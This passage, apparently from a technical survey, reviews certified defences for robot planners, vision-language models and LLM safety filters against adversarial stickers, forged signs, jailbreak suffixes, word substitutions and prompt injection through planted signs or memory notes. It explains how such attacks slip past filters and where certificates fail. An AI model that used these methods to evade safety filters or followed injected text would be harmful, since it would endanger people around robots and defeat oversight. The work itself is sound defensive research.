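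Other researchers are extending what the vote covers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters against simultaneous changes to text and image. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) bounds the probability of an event over a whole sequence of actions. For VLMs, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification still works best for single perception components. It lists three parts that remain hard to certify end to end: combining image and text, generating answers word by word, and following instructions.

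## Can planners be certified against stickers, printed signs and changed scenes?

A sticker changes a frame far more than randomized smoothing can tolerate. Patch certificates therefore assume that the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within one region of a known maximum size, which may lie anywhere in the frame.

### Double masking

Most current patch certificates build on double masking, which *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced. The method blanks out parts of the image and compares the answers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several labels and still ranks it as the state of the art for images with one. Double masking works with any classifier, including a planner that chooses between four commands, as long as the planner's instruction stays fixed and its output involves no randomness.

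Suppose the sticker covers at most 32 by 32 pixels of the 224 by 224 frame, about 2% of its area. The masks are blank squares of 64 by 64 pixels, with left edges at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A sticker that starts anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 32 fits under the first mask, one that starts from pixel 33 to pixel 65 fits under the second, and so on across the frame. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks, at least one of which hides the whole sticker wherever it is. Each mask hides about 8% of the frame. Using more masks would allow each to be smaller but would take more computation.

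The robot runs its planner on the 36 masked copies. If the planner gives the same command for all of them, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the robot takes each copy whose command differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a copy's command stays the same under every second mask, the robot executes that command. If there is no such copy, it executes the most common command.

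A certificate requires the planner to give the right command on the clean frame under every single mask and every pair of masks. Suppose this holds for "stop", and somebody then puts a sticker on the wall. The mask that hides the sticker produces exactly the same picture as it would on the clean frame, so that copy still gives "stop". This is enough to rule out a wrong result:

- If all 36 copies agree, they agree on "stop", because at least one of them gives "stop".
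- If a minority copy gives "forward", one of the second masks hides the sticker and brings back "stop", so "forward" fails the test.
- If "forward" is the most common command, the copy without the sticker is in the minority. Every second mask leaves it at "stop", so "stop" passes the test and wins.

Checking one frame takes 666 runs of the planner, one for each of the 36 single masks and one for each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of masks. In operation, the robot often needs fewer runs, because 36 are enough when the copies agree. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per photograph with an ordinary image classifier, but a VLM is much slower. At the speed that Seferis and colleagues measured for LLaVA on four A100 graphics cards, 36 runs would take about 1.6 seconds and 666 runs would take between 25 and 30 seconds.

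### How much masking can certify

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%, within one percentage point of the undefended network's. The table shows how PatchCleanser's certified accuracy depends on what the attacker controls.

| Region the attacker controls | Certified accuracy |
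|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images, on which a single 1% square left 68.2% certified. Two small stickers left fewer images certified than one sticker of the same total area, which left 63.2% of the sample certified.

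The highest figure for a 2% patch since then is 75.5%, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them hide any given sticker. When the masked copies disagree, it returns the answer that appears exactly k times, or the most common answer if there is none. The published theorems prove that enough masks hide the sticker, but not that this rule picks the right answer. Suppose k is 6 and there are 24 masks. The six copies that hide the sticker correctly give "stop", but a proof has to allow for any answers on the other 18, where part of the sticker is visible. If one of those gives "stop" and 17 give "forward", no answer appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the most common one, "forward". Until someone closes this gap in the proof, a safer benchmark is 64.9%, which Lyu and colleagues quote for the strongest earlier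 defence built on a transformer.

### Frames that already contain a sticker

The 666 checks require a clean frame and its correct label, and a robot in the corridor has neither. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the planner's own answer in place of the label doesn't help. If a sticker has turned "stop" into "forward", the mask that hides the sticker restores "stop", so the planner's answers differ across the masked copies and the frame gets no certificate. Double masking may still return the right command, but the robot cannot tell whether the guarantee covers that command.

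MRCert adds third and fourth masks. It can certify an already attacked frame, assuming the frame contains at most one sticker. The certificate then also covers the clean frame, so the certified command must be the one the robot would have chosen without the sticker.

This stronger guarantee lowers the scores considerably. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet images, against 53.4% for PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. Zhou and colleagues could prove for only 15.6% of the images that a certificate would still be available after any such attack. In a test with real attacks, MRCert certified 24.8% of the images that had fooled the undefended network, and PatchCURE certified none.

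### Robot arms

Masking is also harder to use with VLAs, because their motor commands shift a little under almost any mask. Training the model to resist stickers requires no masks, but it gives no formal guarantee. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* retrains OpenVLA's image encoder on stickers generated by an attack that runs during training. The attack periodically restarts from random noise so that the encoder doesn't adapt to a single sticker. The encoder learns to produce nearly the same vectors with a sticker as without one. The robot then needs only one run of the model per decision, but nobody can say how it will respond to a sticker unlike those in training.

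*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to VLAs by replacing exact agreement with a tolerance. It first records how much each second mask normally changes the action in clean runs, where nobody interferes, and then uses more clean runs to set the tolerance. At each decision, the robot looks for a first mask whose action stays within tolerance under all the second masks. One of those second masks hides the sticker, so the action is provably close to one the model would have chosen without seeing the sticker. The proof holds even if the sticker moves between decisions.

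The table shows results under patch attacks, averaged over the four LIBERO suites for the simulated arm. A run counts as certified if it succeeds and every decision in it passes the check.

| Model | Successful runs | Successful and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| π0.5, physical arm, 10 runs | 60% | 30% |

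On the physical arm, the attack alone had cut success from 90% to 40%.

These percentages guarantee less than PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, which is a lower bound for every possible sticker. CertVLA's figures describe runs under particular attacks, and a different sticker could make more decisions fail the check. An action close to the sticker-free one may still be wrong. To derive task success, Lu and colleagues assume that every run within tolerance succeeds. Their measure of closeness averages over all parts of the action, so it could hide a large error in one part, such as a gripper that is open when it should be closed. The tolerance is also a compromise, since their main setting allows up to half of all clean runs to fail the check.

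### When the sticker is as large as a real sign

Masking looks better on ImageNet than it should because the objects there usually fill much of the picture. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, where a few digits or a small symbol determine the answer. With two normally trained networks, it certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. With one of these networks, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look alike.

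Retraining on masked signs raised the certified accuracies to 53.5% and 60.0%. Saxena and colleagues explain that the training forces the network to rely on cues away from the centre. This is a problem for speed limit signs. If a certificate guarantees that no patch over the "3" can change the answer "30", the network will still answer "30" when someone paints an "8" there and the sign reads 80.

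A patch certificate guarantees the same command whatever appears inside the permitted patch, even a genuine stop sign. Suppose two frames of one corridor are identical except that the first contains a stop sign small enough to fit inside the patch. The right command is "stop" in the first frame and "forward" in the second. A certificate for "forward" in the second frame also guarantees "forward" in the first, so no planner can have correct certificates for both. A better network or a faster verifier cannot change this, because it follows from letting the patch contain anything.

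Signs up to twice as large have the same problem. Suppose it takes two patches side by side to hide the sign. A third frame that contains only the sign's left half differs by one patch from the frame with the sign, and by the other patch from the frame without it. If "stop" were certified for the frame with the sign and "forward" for the frame without it, the planner would have to give both answers for the third frame. A certified answer therefore cannot depend on anything that two patches could hide, which is why double masking has to test pairs of masks.

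Many real signs are small enough to fit inside a certified patch. In a 224 by 224 pixel frame from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fits inside a 32 by 32 pixel patch from about 2.6 metres away. A nurse 1.7 metres tall fits inside it from about six metres. A car with correct certificates for the empty road at this patch size could not react to the stop sign until the car was almost level with it. A higher resolution would not help, because a forger can print a sign as large as the real one, so the patch would have to grow with the resolution.

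Tramèr and colleagues described the general conflict between ignoring harmless changes and noticing important ones. The conflict is especially severe for patches, because traffic authorities design signs so that a small area of paint changes what drivers do.

### What the ways out assume

A planner could raise an alarm instead of choosing a command. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, does this whenever masking part of the frame changes the model's answer. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for a 2% patch, but the certificate only guarantees that an attack cannot cause an undetected error. Masking a small, genuine stop sign also changes the answer, so real signs would set off the alarm too. Abstaining therefore assumes that a person or a safe fallback can take over, and that the hospital can accept that an attacker could strand the robot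 with a sticker.

The designers could instead let small signs make the robot more cautious but never less cautious. A printed "PROCEED" would then have no effect while a nurse fills much of the frame, and a forged stop sign could only cause delay. But the rule doesn't help if someone covers a real stop sign with blank paper, because the frame then looks like any other stretch of wall.

A trusted list of signs solves that problem by recording each sign's position and meaning in a map. The robot follows the map and ignores everything else it reads. This works if the map is complete and up to date, and if the robot can locate itself without the camera that the attacker is trying to fool. It fails for temporary signs, such as a board that a worker holds up.

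Several viewpoints help if the attacker controls only one camera or the sticker is visible from only one side. They can also show that a picture of a person is flat. But they cannot distinguish a forged sign from a genuine one, because both are flat and appear to grow at the same rate as the robot approaches.

Other sensors give more protection against collisions. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nurse regardless of what is written on the wall, provided the attacker cannot deceive the scanner too. But it can't interpret text, so it can't determine whether the robot should obey a sign.

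### Why printed words are harder still

Patch certificates hold only if the regions an attacker can alter are limited in size and number, and printed text can exceed both limits. A hostile sticker usually has to be a computed pattern, but a sentence works through its meaning, so an attacker can print it on a banner larger than any certified patch.

An attacker can also split a message across several small signs, such as "ALL CLEAR" on one wall and "PROCEED" on another, and a language model may combine them. PatchCleanser's method can handle several signs, but it has to test combinations of up to two masks per sign. With 36 masks, that means 666 combinations for one sign, 66,711 for two and about 2.4 million for three. Accuracy also drops as the masks hide more of the scene. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing method could certify any image against two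 patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each covering less than 5% of the frame.

Limiting the sign's position doesn't help either, since the CHAI signs worked even beside the route. The words could also appear on a shirt, a screen or a parcel.

Even if a certificate covered all of this, it would make the planner ignore genuine text of the same size, including the sign for Ward 4. The hospital wants the robot to use text in the scene as information but not follow it as orders, and no limit on pixels expresses that distinction.

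### Lighting and rotation

Some physical changes affect every pixel but are easy to describe. If the light in the corridor changes evenly, for example, every pixel value changes by the same amount, b. The three-pixel planner's score was x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ + 30, which was 30 for the original image. Adding b to every pixel changes the score by b + 2b − 2b = b. The planner therefore keeps "stop" under any brightening, and under any dimming of less than 30 levels. Its certified ℓ∞ radius was only 6, because an attacker could raise some pixels and lower others.

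Rotation also has a single parameter, the angle, but the arithmetic is harder because each pixel of a rotated image blends several pixels of the original, in proportions that depend on the angle. A verifier has to bound these blends over a whole range of angles. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this problem, including DeepG, which works from the formula for the transformation, and TSS, which extends randomized smoothing to transformed images.

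The guarantee holds only as far as the formula describes the scene. A passing cloud may darken one wall more than the other, which a uniform change in brightness does not capture. When the robot turns, its camera sees surfaces that were hidden before, and rotating the old picture cannot reveal them.

Changes such as fog or an unfamiliar style of furniture can't be described by a simple formula. Some researchers train an image generator on examples of the change and certify the classifier along a path through the generator's internal representation. This method needs a lot of data for each kind of change, and the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

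### Directions described in words

Yang and colleagues avoid the extra data by describing the change in words. Their method applies to CLIP and similar VLMs, which do not generate text. These models turn the image and each candidate description into vectors of length 1, then choose the description whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector.

In one example, the image shows gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and the question is whether CLIP would still recognise it if it were more triangular. The text vectors for "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza" define a plane. The method splits the image's vector into a part within this plane and a remainder at right angles to it. It then rotates the part within the plane towards the second prompt's vector, keeping its length and the remainder fixed.

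When the turning part stands at an angle φ, the difference between the scores of any two classes has the form

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are numbers that the method calculates from the vectors. The answer can change only where such a difference is zero, and school trigonometry gives those angles exactly. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.3 cos φ − 0.4 sin φ + 0.1, the image starts at 0 degrees and the second prompt lies at 60. The lead reaches zero at about 48 degrees, so if no other class overtakes it sooner, the certificate covers the first 81% of the path. For the gyoza, the answer stayed the same for 77% of the path and then became "samosa".

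To test whether these paths resemble real changes, Yang and colleagues compared them with paths fitted to sequences of images. They measured the share of each path on which the answer stayed the same, then averaged the difference in that share between the two kinds of path. On generated images of pets, flowers and food, the average difference was at most 9.6 percentage points when prompts alone defined the path. It reached 19.3 points for an older method that draws a straight line between two images.

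Results on real photographs were more mixed. For aircraft seen from different viewpoints, the prompt-based path was off by 26.8 points, against 31.9 for the straight line. For aircraft backgrounds it did slightly worse, at 14.9 points against 13.0. Many of the differences were zero, but Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen when the answer never changes along the photographic path, in which case a zero is weak evidence that the method finds the right boundary. The test is also partly circular, because CLIP itself put the real photographs in order.

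The calculation is exact, but it concerns an arc inside CLIP's representation. For the delivery robot, the arc might run between the prompts "a corridor with a nurse" and "a dark corridor with a nurse". There is no proof that switching off a lamp moves the image's vector along that arc. The certificate doesn't cover how the lamp changes the light, how the camera turns the light into pixels, or how the encoder turns the pixels into a vector. Some points on the arc may not correspond to any possible photograph, and the vectors of real photographs of dark corridors may lie far from it.

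Yang and colleagues allow the real vector to lie up to a distance δ from the arc. The answer is still certain wherever the lead over each rival class is larger than δ times the distance between the two classes' text vectors. But they choose values of δ for their experiments and do not measure it for real scenes. A guarantee about the corridor would need a proven limit on δ for every lamp, nurse and camera position that the robot might encounter. Proving that limit means certifying the image encoder against physical changes, which the description in words was meant to avoid.

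## Can text, and text together with images, be certified?

The delivery robot's other input is its instruction, "Take this box to Ward 4 and give way to people." Image certificates rely on a scale from small changes to large ones. Text has no natural equivalent because its tokens are discrete word fragments, so an instruction can't be shifted slightly from "stop" toward "go".

Researchers usually count edits instead. The ℓ0 distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where their tokens differ. Like edit distance, this count does not measure meaning, since changing one word turns "give way to people" into "give chase to people".

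Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive a limit from this problem in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. If the harmful meaning of a request depends on K tokens, replacing all K removes the harm. A detector that judges meaning correctly must change its answer by then, so a correct certificate can cover at most K − 1 replacements. By their own reading of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, K − 1 averaged 2.12. Even a perfect certificate against arbitrary replacements would therefore cover only about two tokens of a short request.

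### Lists of permitted words

Early text certificates restrict what the attacker may write instead of counting edits. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows each word to be replaced only by words from a given set. If each of the 11 words in the robot's instruction has five replacements, there are 6¹¹ possible versions, or about 363 million. For each word, the method computes a range that contains the vectors of the word and its replacements. It then passes these ranges through the network with interval bound propagation, so it doesn't have to test every version. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses a similar method for substitutions of synonyms and single characters.

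Intervals become too wide in deep networks, including text models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds were too loose to use for BERT, an early transformer. Its method reached a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB film reviews and 90.6% on Yelp reviews. The task was only to decide whether a review was favourable, which is far simpler than planning.

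Newer models still need this kind of protection, since *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which replacing one word with a synonym reverses a large language model's judgement of a text. But a word-list certificate covers only substitutions on the list. It would not cover changing "Ward 4" to "Ward 5", which are not synonyms, or adding a sentence.

### Erase-and-check

In a jailbreak, a user adds text to a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a certified defence called erase-and-check, which relies on a filter that classifies text as harmful or safe.

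To guard against text added at the end, the procedure applies the filter to the whole request, then to the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system rejects the request. Suppose the filter recognises "Run over the nurse" as harmful, and an attacker appends 15 tokens that mislead it. With d set to 20, one of the shortened versions is "Run over the nurse", so the system still rejects the request. The same reasoning applies to any added text of up to d tokens and any filter that recognises the original request as harmful.

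The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% on 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2, an open-weight language model, as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. Without the erasing step, an attack with 12 computed tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

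The number of versions that the filter must check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number for a received text of 20 tokens, up to six of which the attacker may have added.

| Permitted attack | Versions to check | Growth with text length n and limit d |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix: tokens at the end | 7 | d |
| Insertion: one block anywhere | 106 | n × d |
| Infusion: tokens scattered anywhere | 60,460 | nᵈ |

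With DistilBERT on one A100 graphics card, checking for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four, and 28 seconds for up to six.

Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm, because the system rejects a request if the filter labels even one version "harmful". In suffix mode, the system accepted at least 97% of safe requests with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 did worse in insertion mode. Even a perfect filter would leave some false alarms. If the robot's order includes "do not block the fire exit", erasing "do not" leaves "block the fire exit", which the filter should reject.

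Added words can also make a harmful request harmless, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". Erase-and-check would still reject this prompt, by design. Its guarantee does not cover replaced or deleted words, because erasing cannot restore the original request.

### The knapsack certificate

Chen and colleagues handle word substitutions by voting over noisy copies of the request, as randomized smoothing does for images. The noise keeps each token with probability 1 − β and otherwise replaces it with either a mask or a random token. A second model tries to repair each copy, and a detector labels each result. If the share of "harmful" labels reaches a threshold τ, the system rejects the request.

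Suppose the detector labels a share p of the original request's noisy copies harmful. The certificate depends on the lowest share that any detector with this p could produce after an attack. Chen and colleagues express this as a knapsack problem in which each possible noisy text is an item. An item's weight is the probability that the original request produces this text, and its value is the probability that the attacked request does. The worst detector labels as harmful the set of texts that has the lowest total value for a total weight of p. The algorithm finds this set by sorting the items by value divided by weight and adding them, lowest ratio first, until their total weight reaches p.

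Erasure makes the calculation easy. Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. If a noisy copy still shows any of the d original tokens, the attacked request could not have produced it, so its value is zero. If the noise has erased all d positions, both requests produce the copy with equal probability. Copies of this second kind make up a share βᵈ of the total. The worst detector packs the worthless copies first, so the guaranteed share after the attack is

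p − (1 − βᵈ).

Even if p is 1, this is only βᵈ for d replaced tokens. When β is 0.25, that is 25% for one token, 6.25% for two and 1.6% for three. A majority vote needs more than 50%, so at this β it cannot certify robustness to even one replaced token.

Chen and colleagues therefore set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0046%, and reject a request if even that share of its copies looks harmful. This allows a certificate for up to seven tokens, since 0.25⁷ is 0.0061%, which is above τ, and 0.25⁸ is 0.0015%, which is below it. To reach seven, the tester has to know p very precisely. With 10,000 copies and 99% confidence, a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 99.954%, and the limit falls to five. Random replacement can give a better certificate than erasure for the same p, but the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

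With β at 0.1 and random replacement as the noise, the average certified radius against arbitrary replacements was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o and 1.54 for one based on Llama 3 8B. The first figure is close to 2.12, the limit set by the meaning of the requests. With erasure as the noise, using GPT-4o to repair the texts raised the Llama 3 detector's radius from 1.82 to 2.76, above that limit. GPT-4o could reconstruct a harmful request from its context after the harmful words had been erased, so the detector still labelled the text harmful when it no longer was. Tramèr and colleagues found the same excessive invariance in digit classifiers.

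To handle attacks that add text at the end, Chen and colleagues keep the first ten tokens free of noise, append filler and treat the attack as replacements anywhere after those ten tokens. With this method, the average radius for Llama 3 was 6.41 tokens. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions that shift the rest of the text. Random deletion, which *AdaptDel* (2025) uses as its noise, may suit such changes better.

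These certificates require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies per request, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics cards. However, testing with attacks alone would have been misleading. Their strongest attack reduced refusals to 0–2% for defences without randomness, but models with randomized defences still refused 62–88% of requests. Chen and colleagues believe the noise mainly makes attacks harder to find, because a plain suffix such as "do not answer this question" could change the detector's label.

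### Two weaker claims

The same arithmetic shows that another published certificate overstates robustness. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the model random selections of the user's tokens and take a majority vote. Let q be the probability that a selection contains none of the altered tokens. The attack can change at most a share 1 − q of the votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than 2 − 2q. Their formula requires a lead of only 1 − 2q.

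Suppose a request has 20 tokens and each selection contains ten of them. The detector labels 51% of selections harmful, 50% because they contain one particular word and 1% for other reasons. For a single altered token, q is 0.5, so the formula accepts any lead above zero and certifies a radius of one token. But replacing that word can cut the harmful vote to 1%, so the radius from this formula is not a proof. Cheng and colleagues also report that attack success on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence that the defence is useful.

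*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt. Its guarantee assumes that once the noise has changed at least k characters of the attacker's suffix, the attack works with probability at most ε. Any estimate of ε has to come from known attacks, so the guarantee may fail for a new suffix that tolerates more noise.

### Why two certificates do not add up to one

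The order "Drive straight on" is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous when a nurse is in the way. The robot's safety can therefore depend on the text and image together, and an attacker may change both.

An image certificate applies only when the text is unchanged, and vice versa, so having both certificates does not guarantee safety when both inputs change. Suppose a planner outputs "stop" while the score 1 − a − b is above zero, where a measures the change to the image and b the change to the text. If only one input changes, any change below 1 is safe. But if a and b are both 0.6, the score is −0.2 and the robot moves, even though each change is within its own limit.

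Delattre and colleagues prove that certificates from randomized smoothing have the same problem. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces parts of the text. For any noisy pair of text and image, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the attacked input produces it, divided by the probability that the original does. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the pair's ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's. The worst classifier labels the pairs with the lowest ratios "unsafe", up to some cutoff, as in the knapsack problem.

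If the cutoff is 2, a pair with a text ratio of 1 and an image ratio of 1.5 is below it, because the product is 1.5. A pair with ratios of 4 and 0.4 is also below it, with a product of 1.6, but a pair with ratios of 4 and 1.5 has a product of 6 and is above it. The calculation has to treat both inputs together, because any separate cutoffs for text and image that admitted the first two pairs would also admit the third.

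### The joint algorithm

To certify that an input stays "unsafe" after an attack on d tokens and an ℓ2 image change of size r, the procedure takes five steps:

1. Run the classifier on 10,000 noisy pairs and calculate a lower limit p on the share it labels "unsafe".
2. List the possible text ratios γᵢ for an attack on d tokens, with the probability wᵢ of each under the original text's noise. For random replacement these depend only on d, so the program need not try every possible text.
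3. Find the cutoff t below which a share p of the original's noisy pairs lies.
4. Calculate the share V of the attacked input's noisy pairs below the same cutoff.
5. If V is above τ, the certificate holds. Repeat with other values of r to find the largest one.

The third step solves the equation

Σ wᵢ Φ(zᵢ) = p, where zᵢ = (r²/2 + σ²(ln t − ln γᵢ)) / (σr),

and the fourth step calculates

V = Σ wᵢ γᵢ Φ(zᵢ − r/σ).

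As in ordinary smoothing, σ is the standard deviation of the image noise and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Text ratios alone take only a few values, so there might be no cutoff that gives exactly p. The Gaussian noise spreads the products over a continuous range, so exactly one cutoff gives p, and a computer can find it quickly.

Erasure noise again makes the formula simple enough to show how raising one budget lowers the other. The table assumes σ = 1, β = 0.25 and p = 99.95%, which is about the highest p provable with 10,000 copies.

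| Changed tokens | Image radius with τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Image radius with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6.4 | none |
| 2 | 5.6 | none |
| 3 | 4.6 | none |
| 4 | 3.4 | none |
| 5 | 1.6 | none |
| 6 | none | none |

The low threshold makes every certificate against changed text possible, and it also more than doubles the radius for the image alone.

### The test on LLaVA-Guard

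Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, an open classifier that checks text and images against a written safety policy. They wanted inputs that are unsafe only in combination, such as the caption "Look how many people love you" on an image that turns it into an insult. They started from the public Hateful Memes dataset and discarded memes whose text alone was unsafe. They then used an image editor to remove the writing from the pictures and checked that each picture alone was safe. They kept the 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard still classified as unsafe.

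The averages below compare the methods on only the 100 examples for which text-only or joint smoothing gave a non-trivial certificate. If the other 300 counted as zero, the averages for joint smoothing would fall to about 0.9 for the image and 0.8 tokens for the text.

| Method, text added at the end | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only smoothing | 3.99 | 0 |
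| Text-only smoothing | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint smoothing | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds one token, so the two joint figures do not describe a single guarantee. At a joint budget of three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, the method certified 38% of examples with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing, even when the image was practically unchanged.

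When the attacker could replace any token in the text, the average joint budget was 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Budgets are whole numbers, so at least two thirds of the examples had no certificate against even one replaced token. This is partly because changing a single word in the caption, such as "love" to "hate", can reverse the label. Noise over the whole text also destroys the message. With β at 0.25, such noise reduced LLaVA-Guard's accuracy to about a third, but accuracy stayed above 90% when the noise affected only the added region.

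With more noise in that region, the method can certify robustness to more added tokens, but for fewer examples. At β = 0.1, it certified 82% of examples, with an average maximum of 2.29 added tokens. At β = 1, it certified 41%, with an average maximum of 8. But at β = 1 the noise replaces every token in the region, so the classifier receives none of the original text there, and the robot could be equally robust by ignoring the end of every order.

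Delattre and colleagues also tried a rival method, MMCert, which shows the classifier random parts of the text and image. With half of each visible, the average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12%, and they report that none of the 100 examples passed the threshold. The threshold in that comparison must have been higher than 0.0046%, because an average of 12% means that at least one example was far above that figure. The loss of votes is real, but they used a stricter standard for MMCert than for the joint method.

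Tracing the full range of text and image budgets took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for image-only smoothing. At 500 seconds each, certifying the 1,200 decisions of a ten-minute delivery would take almost a week. A faster version took 44 seconds per input but gave smaller certificates.

### What the low threshold does to false alarms

With the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a system rejects a safe input if the classifier wrongly labels more than about one in 21,700 noisy copies "unsafe". Delattre and colleagues use 10,000 copies, so a single "unsafe" label puts the estimated share above the threshold. If the classifier mislabeled one safe copy in 10,000, about 63% of safe inputs would receive at least one "unsafe" label.

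Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on harmless requests from MTBench, a collection of ordinary questions for chatbots. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each request. When the detector labelled none of the copies harmful, they could conclude with 99% confidence that the true share of noisy copies it would label harmful for that request was below 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), which is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They used this upper limit as the threshold.

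The reported false-alarm count is therefore zero, but it was measured on the same requests used to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues state that this does not establish a zero rate for harmless requests in general. They also told their detector to label unclear requests safe, which reduces false alarms but may cause it to miss subtle harm.

Delattre and colleagues reused the threshold with a different classifier and for pairs of text and image, but they report no false-alarm rate on safe pairs. Ten thousand copies could not confirm that a safe pair is below the threshold, since even a count of zero only proves that the share is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the threshold. They call the threshold conservative, which is true for missed dangers but not for false alarms. They also expect their results to stay qualitatively the same if the threshold changes, but Chen and colleagues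 found that, for arbitrary replacements, raising the threshold τ to 0.01 roughly halved the average radius and raising it to 0.1 reduced the radius to zero.

An attack by Delattre and colleagues on their own system shows how much this choice matters. Within the certified budgets, the attack raised the average probability of a "safe" label under noise to 74%. A majority vote would have classified a typical attacked input as safe, but the system still classified it as unsafe because it required a probability of 99.995%.

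An attacker could also try to cause false alarms. Kumar and colleagues don't certify against them, which is reasonable for a chatbot because a user gains nothing by making a safe request look harmful. But someone could strand a hospital robot by making its safe instructions look harmful, and a threshold this low makes that easy.

### From a safety label to a plan

A certified classifier protects a planner against only some attacks. Its certificate guarantees that the classifier still labels a harmful request "harmful" when someone tries to disguise it. In a prompt injection, the hospital's order is harmless and the attacker adds the harmful part, so the planner would need a guarantee that the robot still carries out the original order. If a classifier recognises the added text as an attack, a certificate could prove that a few extra tokens will not hide it, but it would not cover an attack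 worded differently from the start.

Many successful injections would look harmless, like the order "Take this box to Ward 5" or a sign that reads "ALL CLEAR, PROCEED". The classifier may correctly label an input safe, and the planner may then choose a dangerous command in response. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantees do not certify an entire deployed system.

They also describe a way to certify a language model's output, in which a judge labels each answer before the vote, but they expect useful guarantees to be hard to obtain. For the robot, the vote would be over commands, and a threshold of 0.0046% would not work because several commands could pass it at once. A majority vote with erasure can certify one changed token only if β is above 0.5. At β = 0.9, a command needs more than 60% of the votes, but the planner then receives, on average, only about one of the instruction's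 11 words.

Researchers studying prompt injection are now looking for better places to apply a certificate. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove limits on filters that rewrite the prompt. *SMSR* (2026) protects the stored notes of an agent that remembers earlier sessions, and assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of notes instead of a limited number of words. Suppose the robot retrieves 20 notes about the route, one of them planted, and the planner votes over random selections of four. The planted note appears in 20% of the selections, so it can change at most 20% of the votes, and a command with more than 70% still wins. This works if several notes contain the same information, but a delivery order usually names the ward only once.

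Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove properties of the agent surrounding the model instead of certifying the model's answers. The proofs compare the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if all its information leaks also occur in the reference agent. Dongol proves this property for some designs and refutes it for others. A relatively secure agent can still leak information if the plan and monitor would permit the same leak in the reference agent.

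## What remains of a guarantee when one decision becomes a sequence of actions?

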